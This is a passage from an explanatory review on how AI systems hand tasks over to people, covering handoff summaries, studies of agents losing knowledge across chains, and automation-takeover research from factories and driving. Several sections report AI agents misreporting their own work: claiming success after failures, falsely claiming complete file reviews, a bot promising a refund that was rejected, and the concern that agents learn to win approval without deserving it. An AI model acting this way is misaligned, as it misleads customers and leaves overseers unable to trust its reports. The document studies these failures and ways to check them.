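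The first line states the decision the employee needs to make but doesn't recommend an answer, although some of the staff Poser and colleagues interviewed wanted a recommendation. Here the bot doesn't know why the refund failed, so advising the employee to file it again could waste their time. If the payment system had reported that the customer's card had expired, the summary should include that and could suggest another way to pay the refund.

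Software can fill in the facts and actions, including their times, from the payment system and the log. The bot's promise is harder to fill in because it exists only in the chat, so a language model has to find it. The summary's line about the promise should link to the bot's message.

The summary can also link to the full chat, the two charge records and the exact wording of the payment system's error instead of including them, because the employee needs them only to check a line of the summary or investigate the failure. Each link should open the relevant entry so that the employee doesn't have to search the whole log. The customer's card details should stay in the payment system, and the summary can leave out the apology and thanks.

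The same headings work for delegated tasks with small changes. If an agent has been booking a trip, "promises made" would cover emails it sent in the user's name, and "actions taken" would list the reservations it has paid for. A colleague who takes over, unlike the user, would also need a line stating the purpose of the trip and any limits, such as the budget.

With the better summary, the hotel employee can tell the customer that the refund did not go through and that the hotel still owes $180 and is looking for another way to pay it. The employee can then ask whether anything is missing. This corrects the false promise and lets the customer check the employee's understanding.

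## How handoff summaries omit or distort the facts

A handoff summary can fail in four ways. The AI system may misunderstand the problem, or it may understand the problem but leave something out or write something false. The receiver may also trust a wrong interpretation. Suppose a customer's internet connection drops every evening because a baby monitor interferes with the wi-fi, and the provider's bot escalates the case after several attempts to fix it.

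| Failure | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| The bot did not understand | The customer gave the times of five dropouts, all just after seven. The bot missed the pattern, so the summary lists only the restarts it tried. |
| The bot left something out | The bot found that the connection drops only over wi-fi, but the summary doesn't mention this. |
| The bot stated something false | According to the summary, the bot changed the wi-fi channel. In fact the change failed. |
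| The employee trusted a wrong interpretation | The bot guessed that the router was faulty, and the employee sends a new one. |

An employee reading a handoff summary cannot tell whether the bot left out a missing fact or never worked it out. A better form can help only with facts the bot left out. Lack of understanding probably matters most in escalation, because systems escalate tasks they have failed to finish, often after misunderstanding them.

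### Liu's experiment with hidden rules

On real tasks, it is hard to tell how much the writer of a summary understood. Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* by building 56 small text-based worlds with known rules and hiding the rules from the agents. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. An agent that takes more than three moves to complete the operation loses.

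Each attempt, or "life", lasts at most 13 to 60 moves, depending on the world, and earns up to five marks for progress. Nobody tells the agent the goal. The rules stay the same between lives, but the layout and starting values change, so a memorised route is useless. The rules of each world fit into 300 characters. No model averaged more than 2.21 marks without the rules, but every model averaged at least 4.61 when given them. A low score therefore mostly reflects not knowing the rules.

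Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before it, and wrote the next note based on what it had read and what happened in its own life.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks with no information. Over lives five to eight, it averaged 4.41 as a single agent and 3.77 in the chain, so the chain lost 26% of the 2.45 marks that the single agent had gained from experience. The loss was 19% for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, and between 30% and 48% for the other four. By its eighth life, a chain had learned about as much as a single agent learns in two and a half to four lives.

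### Where the knowledge was lost

Two more versions of the chain distinguished between the possible causes. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Version | What each new agent received | What the writer of the note could read | Average marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Notes written from the full record | A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
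| Full record passed on | The record of every earlier life | (no note) | 4.29 |
| Single agent | Its own full history | (no note) | 4.24 |

The score fell by 2.59 marks in total, from 4.24 to 1.65. Changing the agent did not lower the score, since new agents with the full record did as well as the single agent. Summarising the evidence once in 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by a further 1.82. Notes written from the full record therefore recovered 70% of the loss. This share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra on its own ten worst worlds, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

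The 70% and 82% figures may be slightly too high. Liu chose the worlds where the ordinary chain had fallen furthest behind, and some of those poor results were probably bad luck that a new run would not repeat. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost (61%). GPT-6 Astra recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks it had lost (83%) on the 29 worlds where Liu tested it.

The length limit mattered less than how much of the record the writer could read. When Liu allowed 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's score in the ordinary chain rose from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. A writer with the full record scored nearly as high with 300 characters and did no better with more.

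### Why the loss is largest at the edge of a model's ability

GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds it could learn quickly. In the 13 worlds it solved within two lives as a single agent, the chain lost an average of 0.03 marks. The average loss was 0.62 in the 20 worlds it solved in three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 it solved later or not at all.

An agent that can work out a rule in one life only has to state it in the note. When a rule takes four lives to work out, no agent in the chain sees enough to find it, and each one discards observations its successors would need because it doesn't know they matter.

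The loss shrinks again when a world is far too hard for a model, because the model has learned little to lose. The four weaker models learned little in worlds like the one with the lamps and dials, even as single agents. They lost the most in worlds that the strongest models found easy. A better model therefore still loses knowledge, but on harder tasks.

This also explains why instructions to the writer helped so little. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 1.65 to 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, but fell to 1.57 when Liu asked it to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. With 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it could not explain lowered the score from 3.83 to 3.49. Instructions can improve how a writer presents what it knows, but these writers had not yet found the rules. In the later notes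 from these worlds, 65% of the content described events in a single life, 18% was false and 16% stated true general rules. Later agents seldom filled the gaps. Across all the worlds, a fact missing from one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes appeared in the next only 14% of the time.

Most escalations involve one handoff, so the bot can usually write its summary from the whole conversation. Facts are more likely to be lost repeatedly when an agent condenses its own history several times during a long task, or when a case passes through several bots before reaching a person. But a single handoff can also lose facts. After one life, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained only 30% of the facts about the rules.

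In Liu's chains, the writer and receiver were also the same model. An employee might recognise a pattern that the bot could not, if the observations reach them. A bot that can't determine why its fixes failed should therefore pass on what it observed, such as the times of the dropouts, separately from its guess about the cause.

No people took part in Liu's study, and Liu does not claim that losses would be equally large in real work. The design follows an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But people in the chains could pass on a route that worked, which Liu's agents could not do.

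### Omissions and false statements in summaries of conversations

Ordinary service conversations are easier to understand than Liu's worlds, and models that summarise them seem to leave things out more often than they make things up. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, tested a model that writes notes for Airbnb's support staff. On 1,200 cases, its notes scored 0.996 out of 1 for truthfulness but 0.842 for completeness, which covers the customer's problem, the employee's promises and the solutions offered. In another comparison, employees' own notes were less complete than a model's, scoring 0.624 against 0.871.

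The truthfulness score may be too high. Another language model assigned it, and that model seems to have missed about a quarter of the untruthful notes when the researchers compared its judgments with an expert auditor's.

Airbnb also found that in live service, the notes reduced handling time by 3% compared with sites that got a summary only at the end, and by up to 9% in complex cases that involved three or more employees. Some of that reduction came from employees not having to write notes, so the time saved on reading earlier conversations is smaller than these figures.

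*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) compared 28 models on 1,800 conversations, including 300 short ones from customer service. On the service conversations, GPT-5 captured 91.1% of the key facts, and 95.8% of the statements in its summaries were supported by the conversation. At that rate, if each summary contained ten statements and errors occurred independently, about 35% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.958¹⁰).

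Models that reason before answering were better at finding the key facts but no more accurate. For Qwen3-235B, 95.3% of the non-reasoning version's statements were supported, compared with 93.9% of the reasoning version's.

More evidence comes from hospitals, where many doctors now use AI scribes to draft notes from recorded consultations. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 356 drafts from their own 2024 consultations. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that was misplaced or misattributed in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

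Officials in Ontario tested 20 AI medical scribes and found at least one problem with every product. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), 45% of the products fabricated content and 30% produced incomplete notes. Physicians objected that the tests ignored the doctor's duty to review each note, according to the medical publisher JMIR.

A scribe can also record a plan that the clinician later changed. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe recorded that the splint had been applied. A handoff summary could contain the same kind of error if a bot offered a refund and then withdrew the offer. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in dialogue summaries, and one type is a question rewritten as a statement. For example, "Has my refund gone through?" could become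 "The refund has gone through."

Few studies examine notes written specifically for a handoff. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does so for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. The model's notes scored 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for physicians' notes. None of the model's errors posed a critical risk. Newer models may have closed the gap.

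### Failed work reported as done

In all these cases, the model was summarising what other people had said or done. False statements seem to be more common when an agent reports on its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

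The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository. Another reported that a website was running properly with its new fix, when it had checked the previous version instead.

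Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a challenged claim. The agent's recorded working time had a median of 5.6 minutes and a mean of 12.7 minutes. These times understate the total delay because they exclude the pauses before the user's messages, when the user may have been reading or checking.

Agents also often don't say that their work is incomplete. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in another 27.5%.

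Agents that made these false claims missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A receiver who relied on such a report would have no reason to check the unopened files.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations from τ²-bench. When agents failed at airline or shop tasks, they claimed success 45–48% of the time, for example by confirming a refund that did not exist. The proportion ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

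In the Telecom tasks, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. This may be because the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked, but these tasks also differed in other ways. The hotel case is more like the airline and shop cases, because the customer has to wait three days to discover that the promise was false.

If a customer comes back after a false claim of success, the employee may receive a summary describing a solved problem.

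### When the reader trusts a wrong interpretation

A summary can report every event correctly and still give the wrong explanation. *FECT*, by Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) at the contact-centre software company Cresta, tested one-sentence claims about invented service conversations. Of the 410 claims that people could agree on how to judge, 65 (16%) were not supported by the conversation.

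The researchers excluded another 84 claims because annotators could not agree whether they were true. All were about the customer's feelings or the relation between two things, such as why a customer had chosen a plan. In one conversation, the customer was "concerned" about a card that had not arrived, and annotators disagreed about whether that meant frustration.

Missing context makes such mistakes more likely. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a model given only part of a conversation labeled a customer's question about a payment function as negative, while human annotators considered it neutral. Misreading the customer's mood may lead only to an unnecessary apology, but misidentifying the cause of the problem can lead the employee to try the wrong solution.

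Someone taking over a task may struggle to notice errors in the handoff summary. In a hospital trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a doctor complained that the scribe had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". The doctor could recognise this because they had been in the room, but someone new to the task has no earlier conclusions to compare with the summary.

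Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A poor summary can therefore be worse than no summary. In the Handoff Debt experiment, one model solved slightly fewer unfinished tasks with notes than without them.

### Ways to check a summary

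As in the hotel summary, software can get the record of an agent's actions from the log instead of from the agent's own account. Smyth and colleagues determined which files an agent had opened from its tool calls and their results, without asking a model to judge. But a log entry can show that an action succeeded without showing that it had the intended effect. The log of the agent that uploaded its code to the wrong repository would have shown a successful upload. The software should therefore also check the current state, such as whether the code is where the user wanted it.

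Asking a second model to read the conversation is a weaker check. Advani tried five models as judges, and none was much better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. A simple statistical program trained on the wording of earlier conversations caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged a tenth of conversations, while the best judge caught 13%. Half the program's flags were false alarms, and it did worse in an industry it had not been trained on.

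Newer models can do much better with specific guidance. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common reporting errors and had it compare each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the faulty claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were faulty. The same model caught only 60% when given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. Even with the detailed instructions, it would miss about one faulty claim in eight, so it can't replace a check of the facts that matter most.

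Links to the record, which the hotel summary also included, could expose some faulty claims. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample reported "All clean" after a code check, but the only output it had kept was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." A reader who saw that line beside the claim could have noticed that it doesn't rule out errors.

Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reports with evidence lead to better decisions. If people take citations as a sign of accuracy, a link that nobody opens could make a false claim more convincing. Showing the relevant line next to the claim is probably safer than giving only a link.

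A summary can also mark what nobody has verified. For an agent that had tested a plug-in only with simulated services, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the successful test and adding that startup in the real program still needs to be checked. Relying on the model to mark unverified claims would be risky, because when Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to explain what their reviews had covered, most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Software could instead mark a claim as unverified whenever no log entry or database result supports it.

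Rewriting the summary from the full record each time has the strongest experimental support, although the experiments involved only AI agents in artificial worlds. Liu recommends storing the record outside the agent's working memory and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. If that isn't possible, a longer summary is the next best choice.

Rewriting a summary from the conversation would discard any corrections employees had made to it. Wu and colleagues therefore designed Airbnb's system to add to its earlier notes. A company could rewrite the summary without losing the corrections by saving them as part of the record.

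The receiver can't check every line without losing the time that the summary was meant to save. Yang and colleagues advise matching the depth of the check to the decision that depends on it. As a rough rule, a check is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the summary is wrong, L is the time lost by acting on the error and c is the time the check takes. Suppose it takes half a minute to look up whether a refund exists, and an hour to recover one paid twice. The employee should then check if the chance of an error is more than 1 in 120, or 0.8%. The error rates in these studies suggest that the risk is often higher than that.

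The same rule is a reason to check before other steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or telling a customer that money is on its way. The employee should check the system where the fact is recorded rather than the chat, which may contain the same mistake as the summary. But if, according to the summary, the internet customer has already restarted the router, the employee can usually accept that, since a mistake would only mean another restart.

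## Takeover readiness: what driving research found and what it predicts here

An accurate handoff summary is little help to a person who has no time to read it or has lost the skill to act on it. For more than forty years, researchers have studied how ready people are to take over from machines, first in factories and aircraft and later in automated cars.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

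In many industrial plants of the early 1980s, an automatic controller ran the process while a human operator watched it and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this arrangement leaves operators with the hardest part of the job and takes away the routine work that used to prepare them for it.

One reason is loss of skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade when people don't use them, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and Bainbridge thought people develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant could draw on what they had learned from running it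 by hand, but later ones would lack that experience.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. In manually controlled plants, an operator might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from an automatic controller in an emergency gets no such preparation. Until they have time to check and think, they can act only on minimal information.

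Watching the controller closely would help, but Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the controller instead, but someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. A controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The hotel bot instead hid its failure by making a promise after the refund was rejected.

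Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and examples, so the paper doesn't estimate the size of each effect. Much of the argument also depends on the process continuing to run. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically. The hard cases are processes that nobody can simply stop, such as flying an aircraft.

### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants performed a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to give advice or make decisions. The researchers varied how much control participants kept and measured how long they took to make decisions after the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions, and how much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how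 much control they had kept.

The loss may come from complacency, from poorer feedback from the automation, or from people thinking less about a task when they receive results instead of working them out. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the last of these, a change from active to passive processing, was the most likely cause. If so, a supervisor could read every step an agent takes and still be slow to take over. A system that only checks whether the supervisor is looking at the screen would not detect the problem.

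*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a follow-up with 30 participants, compared several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. People did better when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked, but those who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered worse when it failed. Endsley's 2000 presentation *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* adds that people were slowest to recover when they could queue tasks for the computer in advance. Someone who gives a coding agent a list of jobs and comes back when one fails is in a similar position.

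Both experiments used simulated tasks and people who had spent little time with the automation, so they are better evidence about lost awareness than about skills that fade over months.

The same presentation describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to a navigation point called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight computer, but its database used R for a different point near Bogotá, so the plane turned away from Cali. The crew noticed more than a minute later and spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards their course, but the plane was still descending, and there is no sign that they knew how close they were to the ground. They had found one consequence of the error and missed another, as a hotel employee might do by issuing the refund without correcting the promise.

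### How long drivers take

A conditionally automated car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then asks the driver to take over. Until then the driver may read or watch a video. Researchers usually measure takeover time, the time from the request to the driver's first response, such as steering or braking.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all done in driving simulators. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The shortest came from situations such as braking for a red stop sign, and the longest from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues report a similar mean, 2.96 seconds, for the 25 studies that Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed in *Take-over time in highly automated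 vehicles*.

Most of this research puts drivers in urgent situations. Eriksson and Stanton instead asked 26 drivers to take back control without time pressure, after they had been monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. The drivers took much longer than in earlier studies, and those who had been reading were slower and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The researchers advise designing for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

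Averages across studies hide slow individuals even more. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A contact centre that measured only the average time its employees take to reconstruct context would also miss the slow individuals.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. The table shows the average difference each change made to the mean takeover time. Each figure with an asterisk comes from five or fewer studies.

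| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having had one's eyes closed* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
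| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 seconds faster |

The first line shows why takeover time is a poor measure of readiness. Drivers with more time take over later because they first check their mirrors, adjust their seat and assess the traffic, not because they are less able to take over. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. Similarly, a fast first reply in a service chat may mean only that the employee felt hurried.

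The effect of distraction was also partly physical. Drivers can take longer to move their arms from a phone to the steering wheel than to notice and understand the request. That delay hardly matters for someone already at a keyboard. Tasks that occupied only the driver's hearing or thoughts had no clear effect on takeover time. They might still affect how well people drive afterwards, but this meta-analysis did not measure that.

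Takeover times don't transfer well even between simulators and real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, compares the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. The times in seconds probably don't apply to a customer-service chat, although the patterns behind them might.

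### From the first action to steady driving

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still drive badly. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tracked drivers for a minute after a simulated car returned control to them on a motorway, and analysed data from 37 of them. The automation switched off after six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds.

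In both drives, people made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds. They then made many more, and their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. Someone who measured only the first few seconds might have thought people were steering well, because the car was still going nearly straight.

Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* describes an earlier experiment by Merat and Jamson with a similar result. Drivers responded immediately to the signal to take over, but braked less effectively than people who had been driving manually. The employees who tested Poser's handoff screen may have had a comparable problem. They replied within about a minute but repeated questions the bot had already asked.

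Merat and colleagues found that drivers watched the road more steadily after the automation switched off at six minutes than after a system that switched off only when they were looking away. They concluded that people regain control better when they expect the change. But drivers using the second system were distracted as well as surprised, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expectation from that of attention. About half of those drivers learned by the third switch-off to keep the automation running by watching the road.

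All the participants had more than ten years' driving experience, and they had used the automation only briefly before each takeover, so their unsteady steering can't have come from skills fading through disuse. It was a separate problem that went away within a minute.

### How much time drivers need

Liang and colleagues examined experiments that had tested particular time budgets and found recommendations of between 5 and 15 seconds. They divide the budget into two parts:

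time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate action, for example to change lanes before reaching an obstacle. In the ten experiments with enough data, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. Drivers therefore need most of that time after they appear to have taken over.

These recommendations may be too low. In eight of the ten experiments, the researchers recommended at least the longest budget they had tested, so an even longer one might have been better. In a study that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

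Liang and colleagues also propose that the outcome follows an inverted U as drivers get more time. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time helps up to a point, after which it adds little safety and the outcome gets slightly worse, mainly because of inefficiency and annoyance. Drivers might also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The curve, which combines safety with comfort, is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured its exact shape.

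The decline has a parallel in chat supervision. If software alerts an employee to every chat that might fail ten minutes later, the employee will probably learn to ignore the alerts. Giving someone more time to read after a task has stopped doesn't create this problem, because there is no false alarm to ignore. An extra half hour with half-finished code is usually wasted time at worst.

### Four separate problems

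Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop problem into lost skill and lost situation awareness, and lists inattention as one cause of lost situation awareness. A short time budget makes all three worse, but it comes from the task, not the person. Each of these four problems needs a different remedy.

A person who lacks awareness of the situation needs information and time to absorb it. A driver can see nearly everything that matters through the windscreen, and what the car did five minutes ago is usually irrelevant. In most work with agents and chatbots, the person taking over also needs to know what happened earlier. For example, a promise made to a customer five minutes ago still binds the company or misleads the customer. Handoff summaries therefore matter much more in service than in driving, and driving research offers little guidance on how to write them.

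Inattention matters most before the takeover, when a person has to notice a failure that the automation has not reported. Once the system detects that it needs help, a sound can quickly bring someone's attention back, but they won't learn from it what happened while they were looking elsewhere.

A short time budget forces people to act on what they already know. The obvious remedies are to request the takeover earlier or provide a way to stop the task. Bainbridge also suggests that for failures that don't develop too fast, operators can "buy time" with thoroughly practised responses.

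People who have lost a skill need practice to regain it. Bainbridge recommends a period of manual work in each shift or, if that isn't possible, training on a simulator. Information doesn't replace practice, because a full account of a fault is of little use to someone who can no longer diagnose such faults. The driving experiments provide almost no evidence about skill loss, because their participants still drove ordinary cars every day.

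### Three people who take over

The table applies the four problems to an employee who receives a transferred chat, an employee who supervises several bot chats at once, and a user whose coding agent has stopped.

| Problem | New receiver of a chat | Supervisor of several chats | User of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing situation awareness | Yes, all of it | Yes, in part | Yes, except for the goal |
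| Inattention while monitoring | No | Yes | Only for errors the agent did not report |
| Short time budget | Somewhat | Yes | Rarely, unless a live system is involved |
| Skill lost through disuse | Possibly | Depends on how often they step in | Possibly, after long delegation |

Reminders to stay alert would not help the new receiver, who was never in the task. Bainbridge's plant operators are a closer precedent than drivers because they had also been away from the process and had to learn its state from the beginning. They knew the plant thoroughly but still came in 15 to 30 minutes early to do this.

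An employee can't take that long while a customer waits. But the customer's patience is a more flexible limit than an obstacle on a motorway, because the employee can extend it. A standard message such as "I'm reading your conversation so that you don't have to repeat it" takes a few seconds to send and might give the employee two more minutes. Bainbridge had this kind of well-practised response in mind for operators.

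People who handle transferred chats all day get plenty of practice with difficult cases, so skill gaps are more likely among employees hired after the bot arrived, as with the later generations of plant operators. These employees may never have handled the simple refunds through which their longer-serving colleagues learned how the payment system behaves.

An employee who supervises several chats can have all four problems at once. If they divide their time equally among five chats, they watch each one only a fifth of the time. Unlike a driver, they can scroll back to see what they missed, but they first have to realise they missed something. Partial awareness may even be a disadvantage, because a supervisor who remembers that the hotel customer's refund was going well might skip the payment system's last reply, which a new receiver would have no reason to skip.

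The supervisor also has less time than a new receiver with only one chat. While the supervisor reads one conversation, the bots continue the others, and any of those might need help too.

Boredom and lost skill are less certain. The half-hour limit on vigilance applies to displays where very little happens, not to five busy chats. At Alibaba, workers took over in about two thirds of the chats in the researchers' sample, so interventions were routine. If bots improve until a supervisor steps in once a day, the situation will be closer to the one Bainbridge described. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people, because people would so rarely have to intervene.

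A user whose coding agent has stopped knows what the task was for but may not know what the agent changed. If they queued several tasks and left, they are probably as far out of the loop as the slowest group in Endsley's experiments. They can easily notice the handoff, because the agent has stopped and asked for help. Inattention matters only for earlier, unreported mistakes, such as deleting a test, which the user might have caught by watching.

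Time pressure, the main danger in the driving experiments, is usually absent when an agent hands over code. The code stays as the agent left it, and the user can read it that afternoon or the next morning. Bainbridge would simply shut the process down in such a case.

A live system is different because the user has a time budget, like a pilot's, and may have to act before they understand what went wrong. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders to a new database and stops halfway. Customers keep placing orders, some of which may end up in the old database and some in the new one, so the repair grows every minute. It would be safer to let the agent start only if software could stop the shop from taking orders, or switch it back to the old database, without waiting for a person.

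The user's skill is the slowest of the four to change. A programmer loses no measurable skill by delegating one task, but after a year of delegating all debugging, they may understand every sentence of the agent's explanation and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Extra time would let them look things up and perhaps relearn some of what they had forgotten. But if Bainbridge is right that such knowledge comes only from use, reading would restore it slowly at best.

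### Predictions

If this comparison is correct, experiments with agents and bots should give the following results.

1. **More time should remove the effect of having been away, but only in tasks that people can pause.** Programmers of equal skill who did not watch an agent should eventually finish its work as well as those who did, though they will need longer. The test has to record whether people use the time, since many will start before they understand the task. If those who read everything still make more mistakes, something other than missing information is responsible.

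2. **More time should not close a gap in skill.** Suppose practised programmers can repair 90% of the faults an agent leaves, and programmers who have delegated such work for a year can repair 70%. With a good summary and no deadline, most of the difference of 20 percentage points should remain. If it disappears within an afternoon, lost skill is a smaller problem than Bainbridge feared, at least for work where people can look up what they have forgotten.

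3. **A long period without problems should harm supervisors but not new receivers.** Researchers could give both groups the same failed conversation, after the bots had worked without trouble for either five minutes or an hour. Supervisors should notice the failure later after the hour. New receivers should do equally well in both cases, because they saw none of it. If new receivers also did worse, the cause could not be their own drift out of the task.

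4. **Pressure to reply quickly should shorten the time to the first message and lengthen the time to a correct solution.** Employees with a 30-second target should repeat more of the bot's questions and miss more of its promises than employees with no target. If they solve problems just as well, the delay between a driver's first action and steady driving has no equivalent in chat.

5. **Advance notice should help supervisors more than new receivers, unless it comes with information.** A supervisor who knows that an agent will stop after each stage can look at its work beforehand. A countdown tells a new receiver only that a chat is coming. If the countdown alone improved their first decision as much as a summary of the same length of time in advance, the account of new receivers given here would be wrong, because their main problem would be surprise and not missing information.

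## Supervising an agent and taking over its work

People may delegate work to an AI agent every day for months, which is long enough for their skills to fade, while a drive in a simulator is too short for that. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. They extend Bainbridge's argument about factories and aircraft to software that writes code and reports on its own work.

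### Mitchell and colleagues' argument

| Step in the argument | Main evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| An agent produces more than its user can review, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. | A study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents, and research on people's tendency to accept automated advice |
| The user loses track of the work and struggles to fix even simple problems. | The same study of developers, older research on automation, and developers' own accounts |
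| The user gets less practice, so skill and critical thinking decline. | Research on other AI and automated systems, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and self-reports |
| Careless approvals become training data, and later agents learn to win approval without deserving it. | No direct test, but related research on models that flatter their users |

The evidence from agents is mainly about attention and understanding, and much of it comes from one study by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The evidence that people lose skill is less direct. People who show lower brain connectivity while writing with a chatbot may still write just as well without it. Those who report thinking less may be wrong about how much ability they have lost.

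One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine only returns results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely and that logs don't prevent fatigue during a long session.

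The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that training on human approval may not produce them if tired people approve bad work.

Their reply about adaptation is the least convincing because it relies partly on self-reports and the essay study. People could stop approving each action and still supervise well if they found a better way to monitor the agent.

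### How often people and agents stop the work

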